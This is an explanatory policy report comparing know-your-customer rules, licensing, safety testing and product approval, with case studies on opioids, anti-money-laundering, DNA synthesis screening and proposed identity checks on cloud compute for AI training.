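# Know-your-customer rules, licensing, safety testing and product approval as regulatory tools for AI

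## What the four tools are and what each one controls

Governments control hazardous goods and services mainly with four tools: rules that make sellers find out who their customers are, licences for the people and firms that do hazardous work, safety tests before sale, and official approval of the product itself. Banks, drug makers, airlines and nuclear plants work under some mixture of these. In recent years legislators, companies and researchers have proposed all four for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often under the name "licensing" or "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. But the tools do different jobs, and one can work while another fails. For example, a bank clerk can check a customer's passport properly even if an official elsewhere misreads drug trial results.

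A know-your-customer rule (KYC rule) requires a seller to establish who a customer is, and often what the customer intends, before or while serving them. If the customer is a company, that can mean tracing its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if it is held in another name. A licence is permission that a person, firm or facility must hold before carrying on an activity, and the authority that granted it can revoke it. An export licence is a special type that permits its holder to send a controlled item abroad or, in US law, to release controlled technology to a foreign national within the United States. A safety-test duty requires a maker to put a product through set tests, or have someone else do so, before selling it. Approval is an official decision, based on submitted evidence, that is required before anyone may sell or release a product. Registration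 in the ordinary sense is much less demanding, since it only requires a product or firm to be entered in an official record.

Four questions separate these tools: what the tool controls, who decides, when, and what happens if the state says nothing.

| Tool | What it controls | Who decides | When | If the state says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC rule | The customer | The seller | Before or during service | The sale goes ahead |
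| Licence | The person, firm or facility | The state, or a body acting for it | Before the activity starts, with later withdrawal possible | The activity stays illegal |
| Safety-test duty | The product | The maker or an outside tester, against a set standard | Before sale | A product that passes can go on sale |
| Registration (plain sense) | The product or firm, as a record | Nobody: the firm files an entry | Usually before sale | The sale goes ahead once the entry exists |
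| Approval | The product | The state | Before sale | The product stays off the market |

Much of the practical difference between the tools comes from what happens when an agency does not act (last column). A new drug stays off the market if the agency never reviews it, whereas a bank transfer goes through without review. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016), a study of US permits by two law professors, calls the first default "prohibited until permitted" and the second "permitted until prohibited".

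The names of these tools are a poor guide to what each one controls. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act, defines "license" to include any "certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission", as quoted by Biber and Ruhl. Pesticide makers must "register" their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs against benefits and can refuse, so this registration is a form of approval. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay on the AI proposals of 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish licensing from registration by the burden on the firm and the purpose of the regulator. A licensing authority reviews and deliberates before granting permission, while registration is closer to a box-ticking exercise that lets the state monitor firms. They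 acknowledge that the line is often blurry.

The proposals they collected use the word "licence" for two different tools. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted large technology platforms to hold a licence to operate, which is a licence in the sense used here. Another group, which included researchers at OpenAI, wanted a "license to widely deploy" a particular model once its developer had shown that it met safety standards. This is product approval, and it would need a different kind of agency with different staff.

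### From notification to approval

The controls on a product can be ranked by how strict they are. They all fall between exemption, where the law leaves the activity alone, and outright prohibition.

The lowest level is notification, where a firm tells the agency what it plans to do and can then go ahead unless the agency steps in. US environmental law has a version called the notice of intent. Biber and Ruhl distinguish notification from exemption because an agency can pull a notified project back for closer scrutiny but has no such power over an exempt one. The next level is registration, which requires the firm to put itself or its product on the record, keep the entry current and sometimes report accidents. Selling without an entry is an offence. Above that is conformity assessment, where the maker or an outside body checks that the product meets set requirements, and the state doesn't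 decide on each product. The highest level is approval, where the product can't be sold until the agency has examined the evidence and approved it.

One law can apply several levels of control at once. All US makers of medical devices must register, list what they sell, and report deaths and serious injuries. For the lowest-risk devices, general controls apply after sale. According to Guha and colleagues, devices more likely to injure someone can also face approval before sale and factory inspection.

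Reviewing every case individually would be too expensive. Case-by-case review lets an agency fit its conditions to the facts and learn about an industry, but Biber and Ruhl argue that it is worthwhile only where a single project carries a large risk or a large benefit. Much of the expense is fixed (lawyers, forms, working out which permit applies), so it burdens small firms most and protects established firms from new competitors.

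Less strict requirements have their own weakness, because somebody still has to read the entries. Sponsors of US clinical trials must record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 percent of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Late reporters risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials were reluctant to impose them.

### Acting before harm and after it

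All four tools apply before harm occurs (*ex ante*). The main alternative is liability, under which the injured party sues afterwards (*ex post*) and the prospect of paying damages makes firms careful. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when each approach does better.

Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, an accident has probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and the accident does harm h. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, this is also the firm's own expected cost, so minimising it leads the firm to take the right level of care. No official needs to know anything about precautions. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that this breaks down when the firm's assets, y, are smaller than h. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. In Shavell's example, a firm with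 $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1,000. It would turn down a $5,000 device that removed the danger, even though the device costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches on four considerations: whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well for modest, easily traced harms caused by people who understand their own business better than an inspector could. It also costs little when accidents are rare, since there are no court costs until an accident happens. Rules set in advance work well for harms that would bankrupt whoever caused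 them, and for harms whose victims may never learn the cause, as with an odourless carcinogen. The usual weakness of such rules is that a regulator that does not know the real risk will demand the wrong precautions. Because the two approaches fail for different reasons, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using them together is generally better than relying on either alone.

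Post-market surveillance falls between the two. The state collects reports of harm once a product is on sale and can restrict or recall it. This comes too late for the first victims but still prevents harm to others if the reports arrive, someone reads them and the product can be retrieved.

### One painkiller under all four tools

The United States has applied every tool described so far to prescription opioids. The best-known case is OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma.

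Approval of OxyContin came first, in December 1995. The FDA says it expected the slow-release version to attract less abuse because a drug that the body absorbs gradually gives no immediate rush. It relied partly on the record of a similar morphine product, sold since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. The label warned that injecting a crushed tablet could kill, but the agency did not foresee how many people would crush the tablets and swallow or snort them. The number of Americans who reported using OxyContin for non-medical purposes rose from about 400,000 in 1999 to 2.8 million in 2003. The FDA added its most prominent kind of warning to the label in 2001 and reprimanded Purdue for misleading advertisements in 2003.

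Safety testing also continued after approval, though slowly. In December 2025, thirty years after OxyContin reached the market, the FDA updated the information on opioid painkiller labels about the risks of long-term use, drawing on two studies it had required manufacturers to carry out after approval.

A second agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), controls who may handle such drugs. Importers, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must all register with it. The DEA can refuse, suspend or revoke a registration, so registration works as a licence. The aim is a closed system in which the drug passes only between registered parties. The DEA also caps how much manufacturers may produce each year. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, found in its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts*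 (2019) that the DEA raised the cap on oxycodone from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and made no large cut until 2017.

Doctors and pharmacists need a state licence as well as DEA registration. In practice, the DEA mostly relied on the state licence. It had 1.7 million registrants and inspected manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but it rarely did the same for doctors, dentists or pharmacists. Only two of its field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies, and the rest accepted a valid state licence. The DEA asked applicants about past misconduct on the application form. Several investigators told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that if an applicant with a valid licence declared none, the agency approved the application without checking with the state boards. A registrant who lost their registration could apply again the next day.

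The know-your-customer rule applies to manufacturers and distributors. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, a supplier must make a good-faith inquiry if it does not know whether a buyer is registered. It must also run a system to detect suspicious orders (those of unusual size, pattern or frequency) and report them to the DEA. No law sets a number above which an order is suspicious or requires firms to set one, as DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* confirms. The duty dates from 1971, but according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *DEA's manufacturer and distributor data-collection requirements are changing*, the agency began to enforce it only later.

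When the inspector general asked for the reports, the DEA's central database held submissions from 8 of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The regulation required the other firms to report to local field offices, and the DEA could not find those reports.

So a bottle of pills could satisfy every tool on paper. The FDA had approved the drug, the amount was within the quota, and each firm that handled it was on the register. The pharmacy and the prescriber held valid licences, and a report of the oversized order might be sitting in a field office. The distributor relied on the DEA's register, registration depended on the state licence, and no one was responsible for asking why one town needed so many tablets. Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019) noted that drug companies facing thousands of lawsuits defended themselves by saying they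 had produced at levels the DEA had permitted.

Compliance on paper was only part of the problem. Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misbranding OxyContin and were fined $634 million. In *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the DEA found that a distributor accused of failing to report thousands of unusually large orders had not shown that it could still be trusted with its registrations. Opioid deaths rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, but heroin and illicit fentanyl account for much of the later rise, and tighter control of prescriptions would not have prevented all of it. The inspector general put much of the blame on enforcement, finding that the DEA was slow and left its strongest powers largely unused. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because the DEA's own policy allowed weak vetting and next-day reapplication,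 and stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have fixed either.

### The AI terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Training one produces a set of *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

Many developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer can ask who the customer is, watch what they do and cut them off, much as a bank can. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the weights. After that, the developer has no customer to check and no practical way to recall the product.

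*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a *compute threshold* is the amount above which legal duties apply. Legislators like thresholds because a number is easier to enforce than a word like "dangerous". But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Guha and colleagues warned that better algorithms were already giving smaller models the abilities of large ones. A model's abilities can also grow after release, when users train it further or connect it to other software, so the model in use a year later may differ from the one a regulator tested.

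*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A legal duty that begins only when a model is sold or released does not cover this use. This is one reason some of the 2023 proposals called for a licence to develop a frontier model as well as a licence to release one.

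## Know-your-customer rules in banking and DNA synthesis

Know-your-customer rules are most developed in banking, where governments use them against money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as lawful income. Banks carry out most of this work by checking customers, monitoring their accounts and reporting suspicious activity to the government. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes proposals to put similar duties on companies that rent out computing power.

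In the United States, these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, administered by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Congress has extended the Act several times, and FinCEN's proposed rule *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) describes the main changes. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for a bank's anti-money-laundering programme: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programmes compulsory and added the customer identification rule. FinCEN later added customer due diligence, which includes finding out who owns a corporate customer.

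The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) states that practically every country now has a framework based on the FATF's 40 recommendations. The recommendations are not legally binding, so governments write them into national law, and the FATF rates how well each country has done so.

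### What a bank has to do

When a furniture importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank collects the firm's name, address and taxpayer number, then verifies them against incorporation papers or an outside database. Because the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners. Under the US rule, these are everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the equity, plus one person who controls the business.

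Next the bank rates the customer's risk. A furniture importer that buys from a country known for corruption gets a higher rating than a local dentist, and FATF standards call for closer scrutiny of higher-risk customers (the "risk-based approach"). The rating also affects monitoring. If the importer said it would turn over $50,000 a month and then receives $2 million from an unrelated firm, the bank's software should raise an alert for an employee to investigate. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN and is not allowed to tell the customer. It must also report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, suspicious or not, and keep its records for five years.

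The reports go into a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 63.9 million searches that year. Police can also ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 positive responses. This is perhaps the clearest use of the identity check, because a bank can find a suspect's account only if it recorded who opened it.

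### The American retreat on ownership

Two US rules on beneficial owners have loosened in 2026. The first requires banks to identify and verify a company's owners. Banks used to do this every time the company opened another account. Under a FinCEN order of 13 February, summarised by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), they must do it only when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. Banks must still monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions.

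The second is the company's duty to tell the government who owns it, which has largely ended. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. The Treasury lifted this duty for American companies in March 2025 and made the change permanent with a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about US persons, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

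The Treasury called the reporting a burden on millions of law-abiding owners. *Illicit Finance* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that total searches of the ownership database had trended downward. But when a bank asks a Delaware company who its owners are, the bank now has no federal register to check the answer against.

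### Asking for untraceable companies

Official statistics are a poor guide to whether firms carry out these checks, because they record only the failures that somebody caught. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman avoided this problem by posing as customers. In their first experiment, they approached corporate service providers, the firms that set up and sell companies, and asked for shell companies, which have a legal identity and can hold a bank account but do no real business. If the seller never recorded the buyer's identity, police who trace money to the company can usually go no further. One provider explained its confidentiality policy by saying that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

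The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011. Each email asked how much it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers randomly varied the rest. Some emails presented a low-risk customer as a control, while others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing. Some cited the international rules, and some offered extra money to skip the paperwork.

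Of the providers who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. Signs of corruption made providers less likely to reply, but those who did were less likely to demand certified documents. Hints of terrorism made providers more cautious, though not consistently. Telling them about the rules had no effect, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay a premium made them much less likely to demand certified identification.

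The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 providers in tax havens to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, which had done the most to write the rules. American providers ignored 78 percent of the emails, but 274 of the 660 that answered were willing to form a company without identification.

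Many countries, including the United States, neither licensed nor supervised these providers, so often no regulator enforced the FATF standard. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect compliance in several countries that did regulate them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that an international standard does little by itself, but much weaker evidence against know-your-customer rules that a national regulator enforces.

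The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the two rounds:

| Outcome, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
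| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

A decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement. Providers did slightly worse in the second round, but the two pools of providers differed, so the decline may mean nothing. The 2022 paper also scored each country's written laws and compared the scores with how providers there behaved in the first round. Stricter laws went with better behaviour, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries. Several governments had meanwhile opened public registers of company owners without checking the entries, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

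A follow-up experiment on banks is more telling, because banks have a clearer legal duty than the sellers of shell companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report in *Replication Data for* that they set up a dozen real companies and sent more than 15,000 emails asking some 5,000 banks for a corporate account. The companies came from places such as New Zealand (low risk), Papua New Guinea (corruption), Pakistan (terrorism) and the British Virgin Islands (secrecy), and claimed yearly revenues of between $500,000 and $30 million.

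*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that a prospective customer's risk made only a marginal difference to whether banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the owners. The promise of a richer customer made no difference, which is odd if banks weigh risk against profit. Findley and his colleagues suspect that banks simply follow habit. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner.

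The experiment covered only the initial email exchange, though. A bank might check the customer more closely before opening an account, and the experiment could not test what the bank's monitoring would detect afterwards.

### How much crime the checks stop

A bank can identify every customer correctly and still launder money for some of them. The best-known attempt to measure the effect of anti-money-laundering rules on criminal finances, Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), puts it at less than 0.1 percent. The underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), are that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion.

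Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive, and nobody knows how much criminal money there is. But even if Pol's rate were ten times too low, the authorities would still be intercepting only 1 percent. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury 2026), an International Monetary Fund book review, gives the long-standing range for laundering as 2 to 5 percent of world GDP and reports that the share has hardly changed in decades. This is weaker evidence against the rules, because laundering might have grown faster without them.

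Estimates of the cost are also rough. Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts spending by financial institutions alone at $206 billion worldwide in 2023. At 11 American institutions examined by GAO, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29 percent of compliance costs on average and reporting for 28 percent, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020).

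Much of the reporting is triggered by the size of a cash transaction rather than by suspicion. In fiscal 2025, firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The Treasury set the $10,000 cash threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that adjusting it would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent each year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies using FinCEN's portal opened about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. That figure excludes suspicious-activity reports, which are probably more useful.

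Defenders of the system reply that counting seizures misses most of its value. Seizure figures leave out launderers who never open an account because the bank asks for a passport. Bank reports also spare investigators from having to find the same payments some other way. Criminal investigators at the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, searched the database in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal 2025, and 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a report. Cases that used the reports had a 98 percent conviction rate over three years. FinCEN's programme for recovering stolen funds has a more direct benefit. In fiscal 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million, partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

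The 11.7 percent is the most informative of the IRS figures. Searching a database takes little effort, and with 21.5 million cash reports a year, many suspects who run cash businesses would have one on file anyway. The conviction rate has no comparison group. Critics see the same figures as evidence of failure. FinCEN's review gives 11.7 percent as the total for all bank filings, and 9.2 percent of those cases began with a cash report. The Cato Institute (2026) instead attributes the 11.7 percent to suspicious-activity reports alone and another 9.2 percent to cash reports.

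Better records could settle part of this argument. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) reported GAO's finding that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how the reports affect their cases. FinCEN's surveys show high satisfaction among users, but GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found response rates of only 2 to 10 percent between 2018 and 2022. The Justice Department had begun building a government-wide database of outcomes through a task force on organised crime, but the task force closed in July 2025.

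Even good records of convictions would be hard to interpret. IFC Review's *A Look at 20 Years of Anti-Money Laundering* points out that a high number could mean that the police are catching many launderers or that there are many to catch.

### Why most alarms are false

Some of the waste would remain even if every bank tried its best, because so few customers are criminals. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 is a criminal, and a bank's screen catches 90 percent of criminals and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million customers, the screen catches 90 of the 100 criminals and flags 9,999 lawful customers. That is about 111 false alarms for each criminal caught, so a flagged customer has less than a 1 percent chance of being a criminal.

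If a share p of customers are criminals, and the screen catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the number of false alarms per true alarm is f(1 − p) / (s × p). If 1 customer in 10,000 is a criminal and the screen wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 100 false alarms for each true one even if it caught every criminal. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that number to about 11, even if the screen caught only 90 percent of criminals. Catching more criminals therefore does little to improve the ratio when criminals are this rare.

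The ratio also improves if the bank can screen a riskier group. Where 1 customer in 100 is a criminal, the same screen gives about one false alarm for each true one. This is the best argument for the risk-based approach, and it is why it is so damaging that the banks in the experiment nearly ignored risk. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal is meant to push banks toward this approach by letting them spend less effort on lower risks and judging them less on paperwork.

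False alarms burden lawful customers, who sometimes lose their accounts. Investigating a small importer's payments can cost a bank more than the account earns, and missing a criminal can lead to large penalties. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025. It is often cheaper for the bank to close the account or refuse to open it, a practice known as de-risking. The study *Drivers and Impacts of Derisking* uses account-closure data from UK banks to examine how banks' risk assessments and appetite for risk lead them to drop customers.

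The experiment on banks found a similar pattern. When a company raised suspicions of terrorism or secrecy, banks tended to accept or reject it outright, without a background check. A bank could turn away an honest business in Pakistan for the same reason as a dishonest one, without asking the questions that would distinguish them.

### Screening the order as well as the buyer

Companies that make synthetic DNA can learn more from an order than banks can from a transfer. A $9,000 transfer looks the same whether it pays for furniture or cocaine, but a DNA order contains the sequence the customer wants made. The seller can compare it with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, known as *sequences of concern*. Most biologists who order DNA have no interest in such sequences, so checking the sequence first leaves fewer customers whose purposes need close examination.

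The seller still has to know the buyer, because a match is not proof of bad intent. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The seller checks who the customer is and whether the purpose is legitimate, and can refuse the order or alert the authorities if the answers are not credible. With both checks, legitimate research can continue after a match, but even a customer with a respectable address has to answer questions before getting a dangerous sequence.

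DNA synthesis companies began screening orders without being legally required to. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes how leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report worrying orders to the authorities. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023.

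The US government then tried to use research funding to give screening some force. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, which treated misuse of AI in biology as one of the risks to manage. Scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met basic information-security requirements.

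The framework also covered benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. With these, there may be no outside seller to check each order. Manufacturers were supposed to build screening into the machine, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Under the framework, the definition of sequences of concern was to widen in October 2026.

President Trump's order of May 2025 interrupted this. It told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that the order overrode the earlier funding requirements and left it unclear what would come next.

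A new framework tied to grants would still leave a large gap because it would not bind buyers who spend private money. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress for clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record keeping. While screening remains voluntary, a buyer refused by one company can look for another that does not check, much as the researchers' invented consultants did with shell companies.

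## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Many developers rent these chips by the hour from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which therefore know who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make these providers check their largest customers, much as it makes banks check theirs.

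Compute is easier to monitor than software. Anyone can copy a program almost for free without the seller finding out, but a large training run needs physical machines that few companies own, and a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance. A provider can also end a customer's access to rented chips at any moment, whereas a seller can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad.

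### The scheme step by step

The duties would begin at a compute threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models had reached that level at the time. The provider would work out each customer's total from the chip-hours it already records for billing, without looking at the customer's code or data. Officials would review the threshold regularly as algorithms improved.

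Since nobody knows a customer's final total in advance, the provider would also set warning levels, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer nearing the threshold would have to pass an identity check before crossing it, or lose access. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identity of every beneficial owner. It would verify these against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent it to someone else.

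The provider would then report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible signs include strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would keep monitoring customers after the initial check. If a customer said it was only running a finished model but its usage looked like training, the provider would have to review that customer again.

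Know-your-customer (KYC) checks can stop a customer only if someone has the power to refuse service. Egan and Heim proposed that BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, require providers to get a licence before selling above-threshold compute to firms on its Entity List. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Their proposal would also let the government order a provider to pause or cut off a customer that broke the rules. The KYC rule would cover all large customers, with export licences required for only a few. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought American providers would lose business and China would build its own capacity faster.

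They also used banking to warn about weak enforcement. American regulators did little to enforce the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider set of roles for cloud providers. As "securers", they would protect model weights from theft. As "record keepers", they would store usage data that investigators could consult after an accident. As "verifiers", they would confirm, for instance, that a developer had reported every training run above a legal threshold. As "enforcers", they would refuse to run a model whose developer lacked a required licence. The last two roles go well beyond knowing the customer, because the provider would be checking compliance with rules on AI development, and a mistake could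 shut down a lawful business.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, used a threshold of 10^26 operations for its main reporting duties. If a training run needs C operations and each chip performs r useful operations per second, the run takes C / r chip-seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable effective speed. The calculation is then:

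- 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 / 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million / 90 days = about 32,000 chips

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $139 million. No provider would overlook a customer that size.

But the customer could split the job equally among three providers. Each would supply about 10,700 chips for 90 days and reach only a third of the threshold, too little to trigger even the 50 percent warning. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer one large cluster, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data over fast connections. That makes it hard to use three providers at once, but the customer could use them in turn. It could rent 32,000 chips from the first provider for 30 days, save the partly trained model, and continue at the second and then the third, since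 moving the file between companies requires no special connection.

Bank customers use the same trick, called structuring, when they split a large sum of cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting line. Congress made structuring itself a crime, and a compute law could do the same. Cloud providers should find splitting easier to spot than banks do, because a $9,000 cash deposit is ordinary, whereas few customers spend $46 million on chips in three months. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. If so, a warning at 25 percent of the threshold would affect few extra customers and force an evader to find five providers instead of three.

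The better remedy is for providers to share customer information, but competitors that do so may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance on this. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The first American move towards these checks was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to launch attacks, and had little to do with AI. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

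BIS combined the two in a rule it proposed in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to run a customer identification programme and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses, and identified its beneficial owners. American customers would have been exempt once a provider had established that they were American. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. The department could have restricted or forbidden accounts for particular customers or countries.

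Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal required checks on all foreign customers and no domestic developers, regardless of size. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to domestic customers at the frontier, since an American company could just as well produce a dangerous model.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule.

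### Whether renting a chip counts as exporting it

Export law left a larger gap, because the United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China but for years did not treat renting them as a sale. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore lawfully use the banned chips in data centres outside China.

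The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by statute. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. It applies where use of the item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill authorises future controls, so BIS would still have to write the rules that bind providers.

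Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that this version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported only that the bill had passed the House.

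A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Providers would still not have to identify their customers.

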